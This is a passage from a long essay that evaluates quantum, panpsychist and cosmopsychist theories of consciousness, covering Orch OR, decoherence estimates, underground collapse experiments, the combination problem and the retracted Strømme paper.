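This rough estimate is within a factor of about two of their own figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, which McQueen (2023) discusses in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* A neuron contains about a billion tubulins, so if one in a thousand takes part, the superposition extends over some 20,000 neurons. The protein involved weighs only about four billionths of a gram, but it has to stay in superposition while water molecules collide with it, each with a heat energy about a trillion times E.

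According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), the 2014 version of Hameroff and Penrose's theory allows much faster collapses. With a collapse time of 10⁻⁷ seconds, the superposition doesn't have to last as long, but it needs about 10¹⁵ tubulins, a ten-thousandth of those in the brain. Collapses would also occur ten million times a second, far faster than the brain's rhythms. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubule vibrations of slightly different frequencies produce slower beats, as two nearly matching notes do.

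### How long a superposition could last

When a water molecule bounces off an object in a superposition of two places, the molecule's path depends on where the object is, so the two become entangled. The object by itself then no longer shows interference. Physicists call this decoherence, and in warm, wet tissue it should happen extremely quickly.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain would be destroyed. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside its membrane, and collisions would destroy it in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical disturbance travelling along the tube in a superposition of positions at least 24 billionths of a metre apart. The nearest ion alone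 would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Both times are far shorter than the hundredth of a second or more that thoughts and movements take.

Faster collapses would not solve the problem if Tegmark is right, because the formula requires about 5 × 10²¹ tubulins for a t of 10⁻¹³ seconds, about 500 times as many as a brain contains.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński reply in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark analysed a different model. In theirs, the superposed positions differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times less than he assumed, so interactions with the surroundings destroy the superposition much more slowly. After other corrections, they estimate that it lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They estimate 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if ordered water and a gel of another protein shield the microtubules.

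Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski's point about distance is fair, but the coherence time they calculate without shielding is at least 250 times too short for the original theory, and the shielding is a conjecture. They also object that Tegmark's formula absurdly implies that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, but their corrected version has the same flaw. Rosa and Faber argue in *Quantum Models of Mind* that decoherence rules out Hameroff and Penrose's model but not every quantum account of the brain. The physicist Henry Stapp, for example, answered Tegmark in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) with a theory that relies on decoherence.

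Laboratory measurements have since found quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which energy from absorbed light lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds and travelled about 6.6 billionths of a metre along microtubules, less than the length of a single tubulin (about eight billionths of a metre). The theory requires a different phenomenon, a superposition of the positions of nuclei that extends across thousands of neurons.

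### The search for radiation underground

Penrose's formula gives the time at which a superposition collapses but not the mechanism. Diósi supplied one in which collapse gives every particle small random pushes. Charged particles emit radiation when pushed, so all matter should constantly emit very faint radiation. The amount is proportional to 1/R₀³, where R₀ is the distance over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. Penrose's approach sets R₀ equal to the spread in a nucleus's position, about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres in a cold germanium crystal.

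Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, where they expected 506 from known radioactivity. With Penrose's value of R₀, their formula predicts about 144,000 more events. They concluded that R₀ must be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about 11 times his value.

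Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, including Diósi, then applied this limit to consciousness in *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation* (2022). A larger R₀ makes collapse slower, so keeping the collapse time t at 25 milliseconds requires more protein. McQueen gives their result as 4 × 10²³ tubulins, about 40,000 times as many as a brain contains. Derakhshani's group called the theory "highly implausible" when combined with Diósi's mechanism.

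McQueen accepts the calculation but points out that Hameroff and Penrose never adopted that mechanism. Penrose thinks collapse acts backwards in time, so that the particle was always in roughly one place and nothing pushed it. Collapse of this kind would produce no radiation, but Penrose has not given the idea an exact mathematical form.

In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026), Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi, agree that nobody has tested t = ħ/E itself. They also report that results from the XENONnT dark-matter detector have raised the lower limit on R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which tightens the constraint on Diósi's mechanism but not on Penrose's formula.

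A direct test would be to put a tiny mirror, weighing about 10⁻¹² kilograms, into a superposition and see whether it collapses within the predicted few thousandths of a second. Physicists have not yet isolated such a mirror well enough. The tubulins in the original theory together weigh about four times as much and would have to stay in superposition for longer, inside a living brain.

### Anaesthetics and microtubules

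According to Hameroff and Penrose's theory, anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules. These gases stop consciousness while much other brain activity continues, and they bind to tubulin, the protein that microtubules are made of. They also bind to many other proteins, including receptors that reduce neurons' firing, and mice with a genetic change in those receptors are harder to anaesthetise.

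If gases cause unconsciousness partly by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay it. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this in eight rats. They repeatedly exposed each rat to the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long the rat took to become unable to turn over when placed on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer, and seven of the eight had a longer average time. The people timing them did not know which rats had received the drug.

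Every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the delay might come from growing tolerance to isoflurane. Four rats that had not received the drug also became 69 seconds slower over about 70 days. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain about 40 seconds of the delay, but the estimate is uncertain enough that tolerance could explain all of it. After the injection, the treated rats slowed by an average of 4.5 seconds a day, and so did the four untreated rats when tested at nearly the same frequency. A control group given drug-free injections and tested over the same weeks would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

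Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the effect with other drugs that act on microtubules, which makes a real effect more likely. But cells also use microtubules to move materials to synapses, so an effect on anaesthesia need not involve quantum states, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes a more specific test, measuring whether anaesthetics reduce the cooperative light emission of microtubules in proportion to anaesthetic potency. Even a positive result would not show whether the light emission has anything to do with experience.

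Other quantum proposals have done no better in tests. The physicist Matthew Fisher suggested that the spins of phosphorus nuclei, which are well shielded, stay entangled inside clusters of calcium phosphate. A test in anaesthetised mice found no difference between two forms of calcium, only one of which has nuclear spin. Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported brain-scanner signals in time with the heartbeat, which they attributed to entanglement. Critics blame ordinary causes such as blood flow, and Ma and Wang know of no independent replication.

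### Entanglement as the edge of a mind

Wiest (2025), whose laboratory did the rat study, argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that the unity of experience is the main reason to accept the theory. Wiest thinks classical physics contains no true wholes. A tornado, for example, is only air molecules pushing on their neighbours, and someone who tracked every molecule could predict its path without mentioning a tornado. If a mind were a pattern of that kind, its unity would have no effects, so evolution could not have favoured it. An entangled system is different because separate descriptions of its parts do not capture how they are correlated. Wiest therefore identifies each unified experience with the collapse of an entangled state.

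An identity theorist can answer that a tornado does lift roofs, because the tornado is the molecules acting together, and that a brain process can have effects in the same way. Wiest also assumes that a unified experience must be a unified physical thing, just as Jones inferred smooth fields from smooth colours.

Entanglement seems to offer a sharp boundary, since two systems either have separate states or do not, but it spreads easily. Decoherence is the spread of entanglement into the surroundings, so a boundary around everything entangled with a neuron would soon include the fluid, the skull and the air in the room. Wiest quotes David Chalmers's worry that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the entangled system is the whole universe. Wiest answers that brains arrange their entanglements so that irrelevant ones cancel out, and that each collapse then determines what belongs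 to the subject. But cancellation can be more or less complete, so the boundary is no longer sharp.

The theory would do better to rely on collapse alone and count whatever collapses together as one subject. That rule still doesn't explain why a person is one subject. A brain has about 10¹⁹ tubulins, enough for some 500 million separate groups of the size Hameroff and Penrose first proposed. If several groups collapsed independently, one head would contain several subjects. *Conscious active inference II* adds that collapses in non-living matter are "proto-conscious" events, so the theory also needs an account of how much organisation turns such an event into an experience.

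Hameroff has suggested that the shared state passes between neurons through gap junctions, channels that connect some neighbouring cells. Gap junctions don't connect two people's brains, which would explain why they don't share a mind. But here the wiring between cells sets the boundary of a mind, as in Jones's field theory. Heart muscle cells also have gap junctions and microtubules, and *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* cites the objection that microtubules occur even in plants and in brain regions not associated with conscious contents. Defenders can reply that only some neurons organise their microtubules in the right way, but they have not described that organisation precisely enough to distinguish those neurons from other cells.

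Wiest says the theory could in principle predict when conscious subjects divide or fuse, as in split-brain patients. The theory cannot yet predict how many fibres of the corpus callosum are enough for one mind, because nobody has measured an entangled state of microtubules in either hemisphere.

### Why entanglement cannot carry a message

Suppose Anna and Ben live in different cities and each has one particle from each of many entangled pairs. The pairs are prepared so that measurements in the same direction always give opposite results. If Anna gets "up", she knows Ben will get "down" if he measures in the same direction. But she cannot choose to get "up", because her results and Ben's are both random, half "up" and half "down".

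If Anna turns her measuring device by 60 degrees, the results are opposite for only 75 per cent of the pairs, but Ben still gets "up" half the time. He can't tell from his own list what she did. They can see the change only by comparing lists, which they have to do by telephone or letter.

Tegmark states that if two systems do not interact, each evolves as if the other did not exist, however strongly they are correlated. So even if microtubules in two people's brains were entangled, nothing one person thought or did could change the probability of any event in the other's brain through the entanglement alone.

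Anna could send Ben a message if her mind could influence which result occurs. She could make most of her results "up", and Ben would then see mostly "down". Wiest mentions theories in which consciousness biases collapse, though his own is not one of them. Any such influence would break the probability rule of quantum mechanics, which a great many experiments have confirmed. Explaining telepathy by entanglement therefore requires new physics as well as evidence that telepathy occurs.

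## Theories that place mind in all matter or in the universe as a whole

Jones, Hunt and Hameroff all suppose that matter outside brains has experience, or something close to it. Panpsychists argue for this directly. Their main argument relies only on an observation about what physicists can and cannot discover, not on electromagnetic fields or microtubules.

### What physics leaves out

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physicists describe things only by what they do. An electron has mass, so it resists being pushed and attracts other masses. It has a negative charge, so it repels other electrons and attracts protons. Physicists define protons, in turn, by how they affect electrons and one another. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not what it is made of.

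Russell thought we are ignorant of what physical events are in themselves, with one exception. Someone with a headache knows more about it than its causes and effects, because they know how it feels. If the headache is an event in the brain, they know something about what that physical event is in itself. Philosophers now use the name Russellian monism for views on which the inner nature of matter accounts for experience. Panpsychists hold that this inner nature is experience, so the structure physicists describe is made up of very simple experiences. Panprotopsychists hold that it is something else, which yields experience only in the right combinations. Russell belonged to neither group, because he thought the basic events of the world were neither mental nor physical in themselves.

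The philosopher Philip Goff appeals to simplicity to argue that experience is part of the nature of matter outside brains too. He holds that all we know about what matter is in itself is that some of it, in brains, has experience. The carbon in a carrot may end up in the brain of the person who eats it, and Goff thinks it simpler to suppose that the carbon's inner nature is of the same general kind in both places.

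Galen Strawson took a different route in *Realistic Monism* (2006):

1. Experience is real, and everything real in the world is physical.
2. Parts can give rise to something new only if their own nature accounts for it. Water molecules slide past one another, for example, which accounts for water being liquid although no single molecule is.
3. Nothing in the nature of parts wholly without experience could account for experience in this way.
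4. So some of the basic constituents of matter have experience.
5. It would be strange if the basic constituents differed so radically from one another, so probably all of them do.

An identity theorist will object to saying that neurons give rise to pain. If pain is the firing of certain neurons, the firing does not produce pain as a further thing, so the parts have nothing further to account for. Strawson can reply that we still cannot see how anything made of parts with no experience at all could be a pain. But this is Levine's explanatory gap again, and Levine did not think that this gap in our understanding showed that experience is distinct from the physical.

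David Chalmers finds Russellian monism attractive because it combines the strengths of physicalism and dualism. Physicalists can explain how pain moves a hand, and dualists can explain why zombies, creatures physically like us but without consciousness, seem conceivable. On the Russellian view, pain moves the hand because the physical causes consist of experience. Someone who conceives of a zombie is conceiving of a creature with our physical structure but a different underlying nature.

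Some philosophers deny that anything underlies physical structure. James Ladyman and Don Ross argued in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) that physics gives us reason to believe in structure but no reason to believe in things underneath it. Every actual chess set is made of some material, but they dispute that the physical world is like a chess set in this respect.

A second doubt is that Goff's inference generalizes from one unusual case. We know matter from the inside only where it makes up a conscious brain. Someone who had seen no planet but Earth might similarly conclude that all planets have oceans. The simplest guess may still be the best one available, but a single unusual case is not strong evidence for it.

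Hedda Hassel Mørch gives a reason to think that the underlying nature of matter is experience rather than some unknown property. We normally observe only that one event follows another, but a person in pain seems to grasp that the pain makes them try to escape because it hurts. If every cause needs a nature that makes its effects happen, experience is the only example we have. A rare condition called pain asymbolia counts somewhat against her argument, since people who have it after a brain injury recognise pain but do not mind it. Mørch can plausibly reply that their pain has lost the unpleasantness that drives avoidance, though this means that only part of the feeling causes the avoidance.

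None of these arguments yields a prediction. A physicist who became a panpsychist would expect the same reading from every instrument as before, so the case for panpsychism depends on simplicity, the explanatory gap and whether the view can explain how a person's mind arises.

### A hundred feelings

William James doubted that separate feelings could combine into a larger one. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) he imagined a hundred feelings packed together as closely as possible. Each would stay "shut in its own skin", ignorant of the others. If a feeling of the whole group did appear, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, a new fact that the hundred do not contain. He also imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a sentence. Even if the men stood in a row, none of them would think the whole sentence.

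The philosopher William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. In *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), James had changed his mind and accepted that smaller minds can compose larger ones, saying that he had given up the logic that ruled this out. Few of his successors have been willing to give up that logic.

In a 2016 essay, Chalmers divided the problem into three parts. The first, which James raised, is how many small subjects can combine into a large one. The second is how the qualities of experience arise. Physicists recognise 17 kinds of fundamental particle, which differ in only a few properties such as mass, charge and spin. People can distinguish perhaps a million colours, as well as smells, itches and moods, and it is hard to see how so few properties could supply them all. The third is about structure. If a person's experience consists of the experiences of particles, it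 should share the arrangement of those particles in the brain, but an evening sky does not look like billions of cells packed in folds.

Luke Roelofs has a good answer to the question of how a few basic qualities could produce the many we experience. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, so one experience can contain others as ingredients, and a few ingredients in varying proportions can yield many blends. Roelofs adds that we may be unable to pick out the simplest ingredients because we never experience them separately. This deals with the number of qualities, but it assumes that the ingredients are already in one mind.

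The part about subjects is harder, and Goff argued in 2009 that it lets the panpsychists' own argument be used against them. One can conceive of every particle in a brain having its own tiny experience while nobody has a headache. If conceiving of zombies shows that physical facts do not add up to a mind, conceiving of this case shows that the particles' experiences do not add up to one either. Panpsychists who dismiss the second thought experiment have to explain why anyone should trust the first, which is one of the main reasons people become panpsychists.

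Sam Coleman argued in 2014 that points of view cannot combine even in principle. If one subject experiences only blue and another only red, a larger subject might experience both colours together, but it would have neither of the original points of view, because each consisted in experiencing one colour and nothing else. The argument is strong against the view that small subjects survive unchanged inside a large one, with their points of view as parts of its own. It does not rule out that two subjects might share an experience while each has it alongside different other experiences. Coleman concluded that the basic ingredients of consciousness must be qualities without subjects. This made him a panprotopsychist, who must explain how the first subject arises.

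A complete solution to the three parts of the combination problem that Chalmers lists might still not explain where a mind ends. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy observe that Chalmers credited Rosenberg with this boundary problem but, in dividing up the combination problem, did not count it among the main parts. In March 2023 they searched a large database of academic papers and found 47 on the combination problem and five on the boundary problem, of which three were relevant.

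### How small subjects might make a large one

In 2016, Goff published a reply to his own argument, proposing that particles may stand in a relation he called phenomenal bonding. When subjects stand in this relation, a further subject must exist, just as a party must exist when enough people are dancing and drinking together in a room. We cannot conceive of the relation clearly because physics describes only structure and introspection acquaints each of us with only one subject, so nobody has ever observed two subjects bonding. This explains why the creature with experiencing particles and no headache seems conceivable. It also means that the proposal names the relation but leaves its nature mostly unexplained.

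Goff considered identifying the bonding relation with one that physicists already study, such as distance in space. Everything in space is at some distance from everything else, so every collection of particles would then make up a subject. A hundred of James's feelings would produce about 1.3 × 10³⁰ extra feelings instead of one, because every possible group of two or more would produce its own. Unger's billions of overlapping thinkers would be a tiny fraction of the subjects in each head, and one reader's left ear and the Moon would together make up a subject too. Goff could instead restrict bonding to certain physical conditions, but he would need to know which ones, and by his own account we cannot inspect the relation.

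In *Combining Minds* (2019), Roelofs accepts that subjects overlap and denies that this is a problem. Roelofs argues that a whole can have an experience because one of its parts has it, as a car can have a scratch because its door does. One experience would then belong to several subjects at once, much as Cochrane suggests that the Hogan twins share a sensation. Coleman's argument is much weaker against this view, because the large subject need not take on the small one's whole point of view. It shares an experience with the small subject and has many other experiences as well.

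Roelofs also suggests that experiences may be unified wherever their owners physically interact, which means nearly everywhere. A person's mind would still seem to have a boundary because of how the brain handles information. I can compare a sound with a colour, remember it and talk about it, but I cannot do any of these things with the experiences of the chair I am sitting on, even if they are unified with mine. On this view, the boundary of a mind is the limit of what it can access in these ways. Access comes in degrees, so there is no hard boundary of the kind Rosenberg wanted, and no exact number of minds.

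Roelofs's answer is the most coherent of the panpsychist ones, but it has an odd consequence. To say why a mind ends where it does, Roelofs needs the explanation global workspace theorists give, or one like it, which is based on what a brain can compare, remember and report. Universal experience plays no part in that explanation, so panpsychism would explain why there is any experience at all but leave neuroscience to explain where one person stops.

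Other panpsychists hold that the small subjects do not survive combination. Seager compares this to the formation of a black hole, which, according to general relativity, keeps only the mass, charge and spin of what fell in. Mørch argues that subjects can fuse in a similar way, so that the small ones cause a large one to exist and cease to exist themselves. This avoids Unger's crowd of subjects, and it avoids Coleman's objection because no small point of view is left to conflict with the large one.

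But particles in a brain still behave like particles anywhere else. A sodium ion crossing a neuron's membrane obeys the same laws as one in seawater. If an ion's inner nature makes it behave as it does, and fusion has replaced that nature with a share in a person's mind, we would expect its behaviour to change in some way. A defender can say that the large subject takes over exactly the powers of the small ones. Nothing rules this out, but it makes the fusion undetectable from outside.

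James's objection also applies here. The fused mind is his hundred-and-first feeling, a new thing that comes into existence when conditions are right. Strawson denied that the basic constituents of matter wholly lack experience, because experience would then have to arise from them inexplicably. Mørch and Seager can say that a mind arising from minds is less mysterious than a mind arising from something mindless. That seems right, but the difference is one of degree, and nobody can explain either case.

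Fusion needs at least a rule for when it happens, and both philosophers have looked for one in physics or formal theory. Seager points to quantum systems whose parts have no separate states, but this proposal inherits the problem that entanglement spreads into the surroundings. Mørch has explored whether panpsychists could adopt integrated information theory, whose maximum rule divides space into non-overlapping subjects. Adopting it would give panpsychists a sharp boundary for each subject, but it would also commit them to the exclusion axiom and to a quantity that nobody can calculate for a brain.

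### One universal subject

If small minds cannot combine into a larger one, perhaps the mind of the whole universe is more fundamental than they are. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2010 that the universe is more fundamental than anything in it. One of his reasons was entanglement, since the state of an entangled whole determines the states of its parts, but the parts' separate states do not determine the state of the whole. Another was that matter might have no smallest parts. In that case there would be no smallest things to be fundamental, but there would still be a universe as a whole.

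Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is fundamental and conscious. On their view, a person's mind derives from the universe's mind, as a dent derives from the shape of the whole bumper. Cosmopsychists don't have to explain how tiny subjects combine, because they don't take tiny subjects to be fundamental. Itay Shani defended the view in 2015, Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager in 2016, and Goff moved towards it in his 2017 book, *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*.

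The combination problem then returns in reverse, as the decombination problem. Suppose a woman does not know whether she has cancer, but a pathologist has read her biopsy and is certain that she does. If the universe has every experience that anyone has, it has both her uncertainty and the pathologist's certainty. But a single subject could hardly feel unsure whether the tumour is malignant while knowing that it is. If the universe does not have her uncertainty, then her experience lies outside the universal mind that is supposed to include everything. Coleman's blue and red subjects illustrate this problem as well as they illustrate the combination problem.

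Goff suggests that a person's experience is an aspect of a larger one. Seeing a colour involves a hue, brightness and saturation, which depend on the whole experience and are not parts from which it is assembled. The comparison shows that an experience can contain dependent aspects, but not that an aspect can have its own point of view, which a person has and a hue lacks.

#### Dissociation

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) summarises the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup's analytic idealism, which holds that consciousness is the only reality and that the physical world is how mental processes look from outside. In this view, a brain is the image of a mind and not its source. Kastrup draws on dissociative identity disorder, in which one person seems to have several personalities, or alters, with their own memories and characters. If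 one human mind can divide, he argues, so can a universal one, and each of us is one of its alters. He compares a person to a whirlpool in an ocean, which is made only of water yet is distinct from the rest of it.

His best evidence is a German patient whom Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel described in 2015. Doctors had diagnosed her as blind after an accident, but during psychotherapy she regained her sight in some personality states. Electrodes on her scalp recorded the visual cortex's normal response to a changing pattern when a sighted personality was in control, but not when a blind one was. People can weaken this response deliberately by letting their eyes go out of focus, so its absence does not prove that she had no visual experience. It does suggest that the states differed in more than what she said.

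Alters usually take turns, whereas billions of people are conscious at once. In response, Kastrup cites reports, collected by the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, of patients whose alters remembered the same dream from the viewpoints of different characters in it. If those memories are accurate, several points of view existed at once in one dreaming mind. But the patients' diagnosis is disputed, and their minds could have invented the extra viewpoints on waking.

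Even if the clinical evidence all holds, it describes what happens in a brain. Psychiatrists who accept the diagnosis usually explain it by severe childhood trauma and changes in how brain systems communicate. The universe had no childhood, and nothing exists outside it to harm it. Kastrup has shown at most that a mind can divide when it has a brain that can malfunction, which a materialist can accept. In a comparison of world views, Bekkers and Ciaunica themselves list a "dissociation problem" as the main difficulty for analytic idealism, the counterpart of panpsychism's combination problem.

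On Kastrup's view, minds are divided along the lines of living bodies, because a living body is what an alter looks like from outside. Bekkers and Ciaunica develop this into what they call biological idealism. They define a subject as a process that maintains itself against decay by its own metabolism, so stones and computers are ripples in the same field but not subjects. This rule gives each person a mind and denies one to a crowd, which most cosmopsychist theories do not do. It works badly for the parts of a body, because cells seem to meet it too. Each cell has its own membrane, takes in nutrients and repairs itself, and many human cells can live for years in a dish. Bekkers and Ciaunica say the main unsolved problem for their view is how living things mark themselves off, and they accept that observations alone cannot decide between their view and its rivals.

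#### Coherence in the vacuum

In 2018, Shani and the physicist Joachim Keppler proposed a physical mechanism by which a universal, undifferentiated consciousness could give rise to individual minds. According to quantum theory, the electromagnetic field fluctuates even in empty space, at its lowest possible energy. Physicists call these fluctuations the zero-point field. Shani and Keppler suggest that this field carries the universal consciousness, and that a brain couples to it when large groups of neurons act in concert. The coupling would bring part of the field into an orderly, coherent state, and that part would be an individual mind for as long as the coherence lasted.

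The zero-point field is real, and the idea links separate minds to synchronised brain activity, which neuroscientists can record. Whether the field could matter to a warm brain depends on frequency. At each frequency f its energy is ½hf, where h is Planck's constant. For a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, this is about 1.3 × 10⁻³² joules, while the heat energy at body temperature is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about 300 billion times more. The two become comparable only at around ten trillion cycles a second. Shani and Keppler's proposal would therefore need molecules that vibrate at such rates to couple the brain to the field, with the brain's slow rhythms switching them on and off.

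If the mechanism works, it applies too widely. Laser light is extremely coherent, so on a plain reading of the proposal a laser pointer produces a better candidate for a mind than a brain does. Shani and Keppler could also require the coherent state to be complex, but they would then face Rosenberg's question about how complex. The lower-levels problem also arises if one brain contains two coherent regions. The proposal explains what separates an individual mind from the universal one better than Kastrup's does, because physicists can define coherence, but it explains no better than the field theories why each brain has only one such region.

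#### Awareness without a subject

Miri Albahari thinks that cosmopsychists created their difficulty by making the universe a subject, because a subject has a point of view and points of view exclude one another. Drawing on Advaita Vedānta, as Schrödinger did, she argued in 2019 and 2020 that the basis of everything is awareness that belongs to nobody and has no objects. This awareness has no perspective that could conflict with anyone else's. When the woman waiting for her biopsy result is uncertain and the pathologist is not, there is no universal subject that has to be both certain and uncertain.

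This does remove the contradiction, but how points of view come about still has to be explained. Albahari says that a subject appears when awareness seems confined to a particular stream of sensations and thoughts. If it seems that way to a subject, the explanation assumes what it should explain, and if it seems that way to the awareness itself, that awareness has a point of view after all. Albahari relies partly on reports from experienced meditators, who describe episodes of awareness with no content and no sense of self. These reports deserve study, but they come from people who have brains and remember the episodes, so they are poor evidence that awareness of this kind exists where there are no people.

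### Whether light is fast enough

The size of the universe matters if the unity of a mind consists in its parts affecting one another, because no signal travels faster than light. Sendall (2026), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, considers any theory on which the parts of a subject must be able to exchange signals and replies within a certain time. For human experience this time is perhaps a tenth to half of a second, so the furthest parts of a subject could be at most 15,000 to 75,000 kilometres apart. A mind that worked at our speed could span the Earth but not reach the Moon, because a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back.

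A slower mind could be larger. One that spanned the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across, would need 200,000 years for a single exchange between its edges. But no amount of time would allow such an exchange across the whole universe, because its expansion is accelerating. A signal that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than about 17 billion light years away, and roughly 95 per cent of the observable universe lies beyond that distance. Regions that far apart can never again exchange signals in both directions, so on Sendall's condition they cannot belong to one subject.

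Sendall aims the argument at theories such as integrated information theory and global workspace theory. A cosmopsychist can reply that the universal mind was unified from the start and, being an entangled whole, does not need signals between its parts to unify it. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the only evidence anyone has about what unifies a mind. The German patients with complete cuts could no longer combine what each hemisphere knew, and the natural explanation is that the hemispheres could no longer exchange signals. If experience can be unified across billions of light years without any exchange, a cut of a few centimetres should not divide it. The cosmopsychist has to say that the cut divides a person's mind but not the universal one, and so that unity means different things in the two cases.

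If the universe has a succession of experiences, it also needs one present moment that stretches across all of space. But observers moving relative to one another disagree about which events are simultaneous. The disagreement is negligible within a brain but grows with distance. Someone walking past and someone standing still differ by up to about four days over what is happening "now" in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. A cosmopsychist could adopt the standard time that cosmologists define by the average motion of matter. A universal mind outside time would avoid the problem, but it is hard to see how such a mind could contain the experience of waiting.

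### The Strømme paper

The most widely publicised recent theory of this kind comes from Maria Strømme, a professor of nanotechnology at Uppsala University in Sweden, who published *Universal consciousness as foundational field* in the physics journal *AIP Advances* in November 2025. In the university's news article about the paper, *Consciousness as the foundation* (Hulth, 2025), Strømme said that the Bible, the Koran and the Vedas often describe an interconnected consciousness, that early quantum physicists had reached similar ideas, and that it was time "for hardcore science" to explore them.

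Closer To Truth's *Strømme's Universal Consciousness as Foundational Field* describes the theory that before the Big Bang there was only a formless field of consciousness, a superposition of every possible arrangement of reality. Strømme represents the field by the symbol Φ and uses mechanisms borrowed from physics to explain how it became a world. One is symmetry breaking, in which a uniform system settles into one of several equally good arrangements, as cooling iron becomes magnetic in one direction rather than another. She attributes this process to "universal thought", a creative force that is not any individual's thinking. In her theory, individual minds are localised excitations of the field, as particles are excitations of fields in quantum theory. She holds that brains shape or localise consciousness without making it, which is close to the transmission theory.

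Physicists at her own university objected within weeks. In December, Brenner and Zabzine's *Statement* for the Department of Physics and Astronomy distanced the department from the paper and criticised the university's handling of the matter. *AIP Advances* later retracted the paper. Uppsala University's *(Unpublished article) Consciousness as the foundation* records the retraction on 13 May 2026 and the removal of the interview six days later. It gives no reasons, but refers readers to the journal's announcement.

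The most detailed criticism comes from the philosopher Lövgren (2026), who in *Börja med människan, inte kosmos* ("Begin with the human being, not the cosmos") traces the theory's three principles of mind, consciousness and thought to Sydney Banks, a Canadian New Age writer. He mainly objects that the theory explains almost nothing about consciousness. He lists twelve questions that philosophers and scientists work on, including which animals are conscious, when consciousness evolved, whether someone can be conscious of a thing without attending to it, what brain activity accompanies consciousness and whether its unity can break down. He argues that Strømme's theory either leaves these questions unanswered or answers them only by stipulation. All six neuroscience papers on consciousness that she cites concern either Hameroff and Penrose's theory or integrated information theory.

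Lövgren is right about the unity of consciousness in particular. A physicist who calls a photon an excitation of the electromagnetic field can say how much energy it has and how it spreads. Calling a person an excitation of Φ does not settle how large the excitation is, why it stays with one brain, or whether a surgically divided brain holds one or two. Waves in most fields also pass through each other and add up, whereas minds seem to stay separate.

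Unlike the panpsychists, Strømme makes predictions. She expects concentrated thought to cause small statistical anomalies in physical systems, and expects brain recordings to show that people who meditate can influence one another at a distance. Lövgren argues that if negative results would refute the theory, it is already in trouble, because reputable journals have not reported such effects. If they would not refute it, he sees no reason to take seriously a theory that can be defended only by giving up established scientific norms. His first conclusion is premature if no one has run the tests she has in mind, but he also doubts that anyone could, because "focused intention" and "coherent mental states" are too vague for an experimenter to know when a subject has achieved either.

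Lövgren's conceptual objection also applies beyond Strømme's paper. Every experience we know of has a definite character. The taste of Sichuan pepper is hard to describe, but it is like something in particular. Strømme's original field has no definite features, so it has no definite experiences, and Lövgren cannot understand what is left of consciousness without them. Albahari faces the same question about awareness without objects, though she can at least cite meditators' reports and has argued for her view at length.

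In a radio interview in December 2025, Strømme said that publishing in a scientific journal had mattered to her, and that getting the paper into a philosophical one would have been extremely easy. Lövgren replies that no reputable philosophical journal would have taken it. The public defence after the retraction came from others. In September 2026, Göran Brusewitz, Tomas Videgård and Adrian Parker argued in the Swedish popular science magazine Forskning & Framsteg that she might be on to something important (*Strømmes teori om medvetandet är värd att ta på allvar*, 2026). Besides near-death experiences and parapsychology, they appeal to what they call negative evidence. After decades of funding, neuroscientists have not explained how a brain produces consciousness, which the three take as a sign that the search is on the wrong track.

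Lövgren answered them in Forskning & Framsteg's *Nära döden-upplevelser ryms inom vanlig vetenskap* (2026). He points to at least three testable theories that have taken shape over the past twenty years, and to the large collaborations now comparing them. He thinks people see stagnation because they expect neuroscience to explain at once why there is any experience, when that explanation has to grow out of work on what consciousness does and how the brain implements it. Many philosophers would call this too hopeful, since the explanatory gap remains however much anyone learns about function. But even if attempts to explain consciousness by the brain had failed as badly as Strømme's defenders say, that would not favour her theory over panpsychism, dualism or the view that the problem is beyond us. Nobody has explained how a universal field produces a person either.

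The retraction does not weaken the positions of Goff, Shani and Albahari, who do not rely on Strømme's equations and whose arguments about the inner nature of matter do not imply that meditators can influence one another at a distance. Lövgren separates her theory from most of panpsychism. Panpsychists such as Strawson and Chalmers locate the simplest experiences in particles, treat space and time as real and agree that a human mind depends on a human brain. His complaint about unanswered questions applies to them in part, because panpsychism alone does not settle which animals are conscious either. But they leave those questions to neuroscientists, whose answers they can accept, whereas Strømme offered her field as a scientific theory that would replace neuroscience as the final account.

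## Tests of awareness or mental influence beyond the brain

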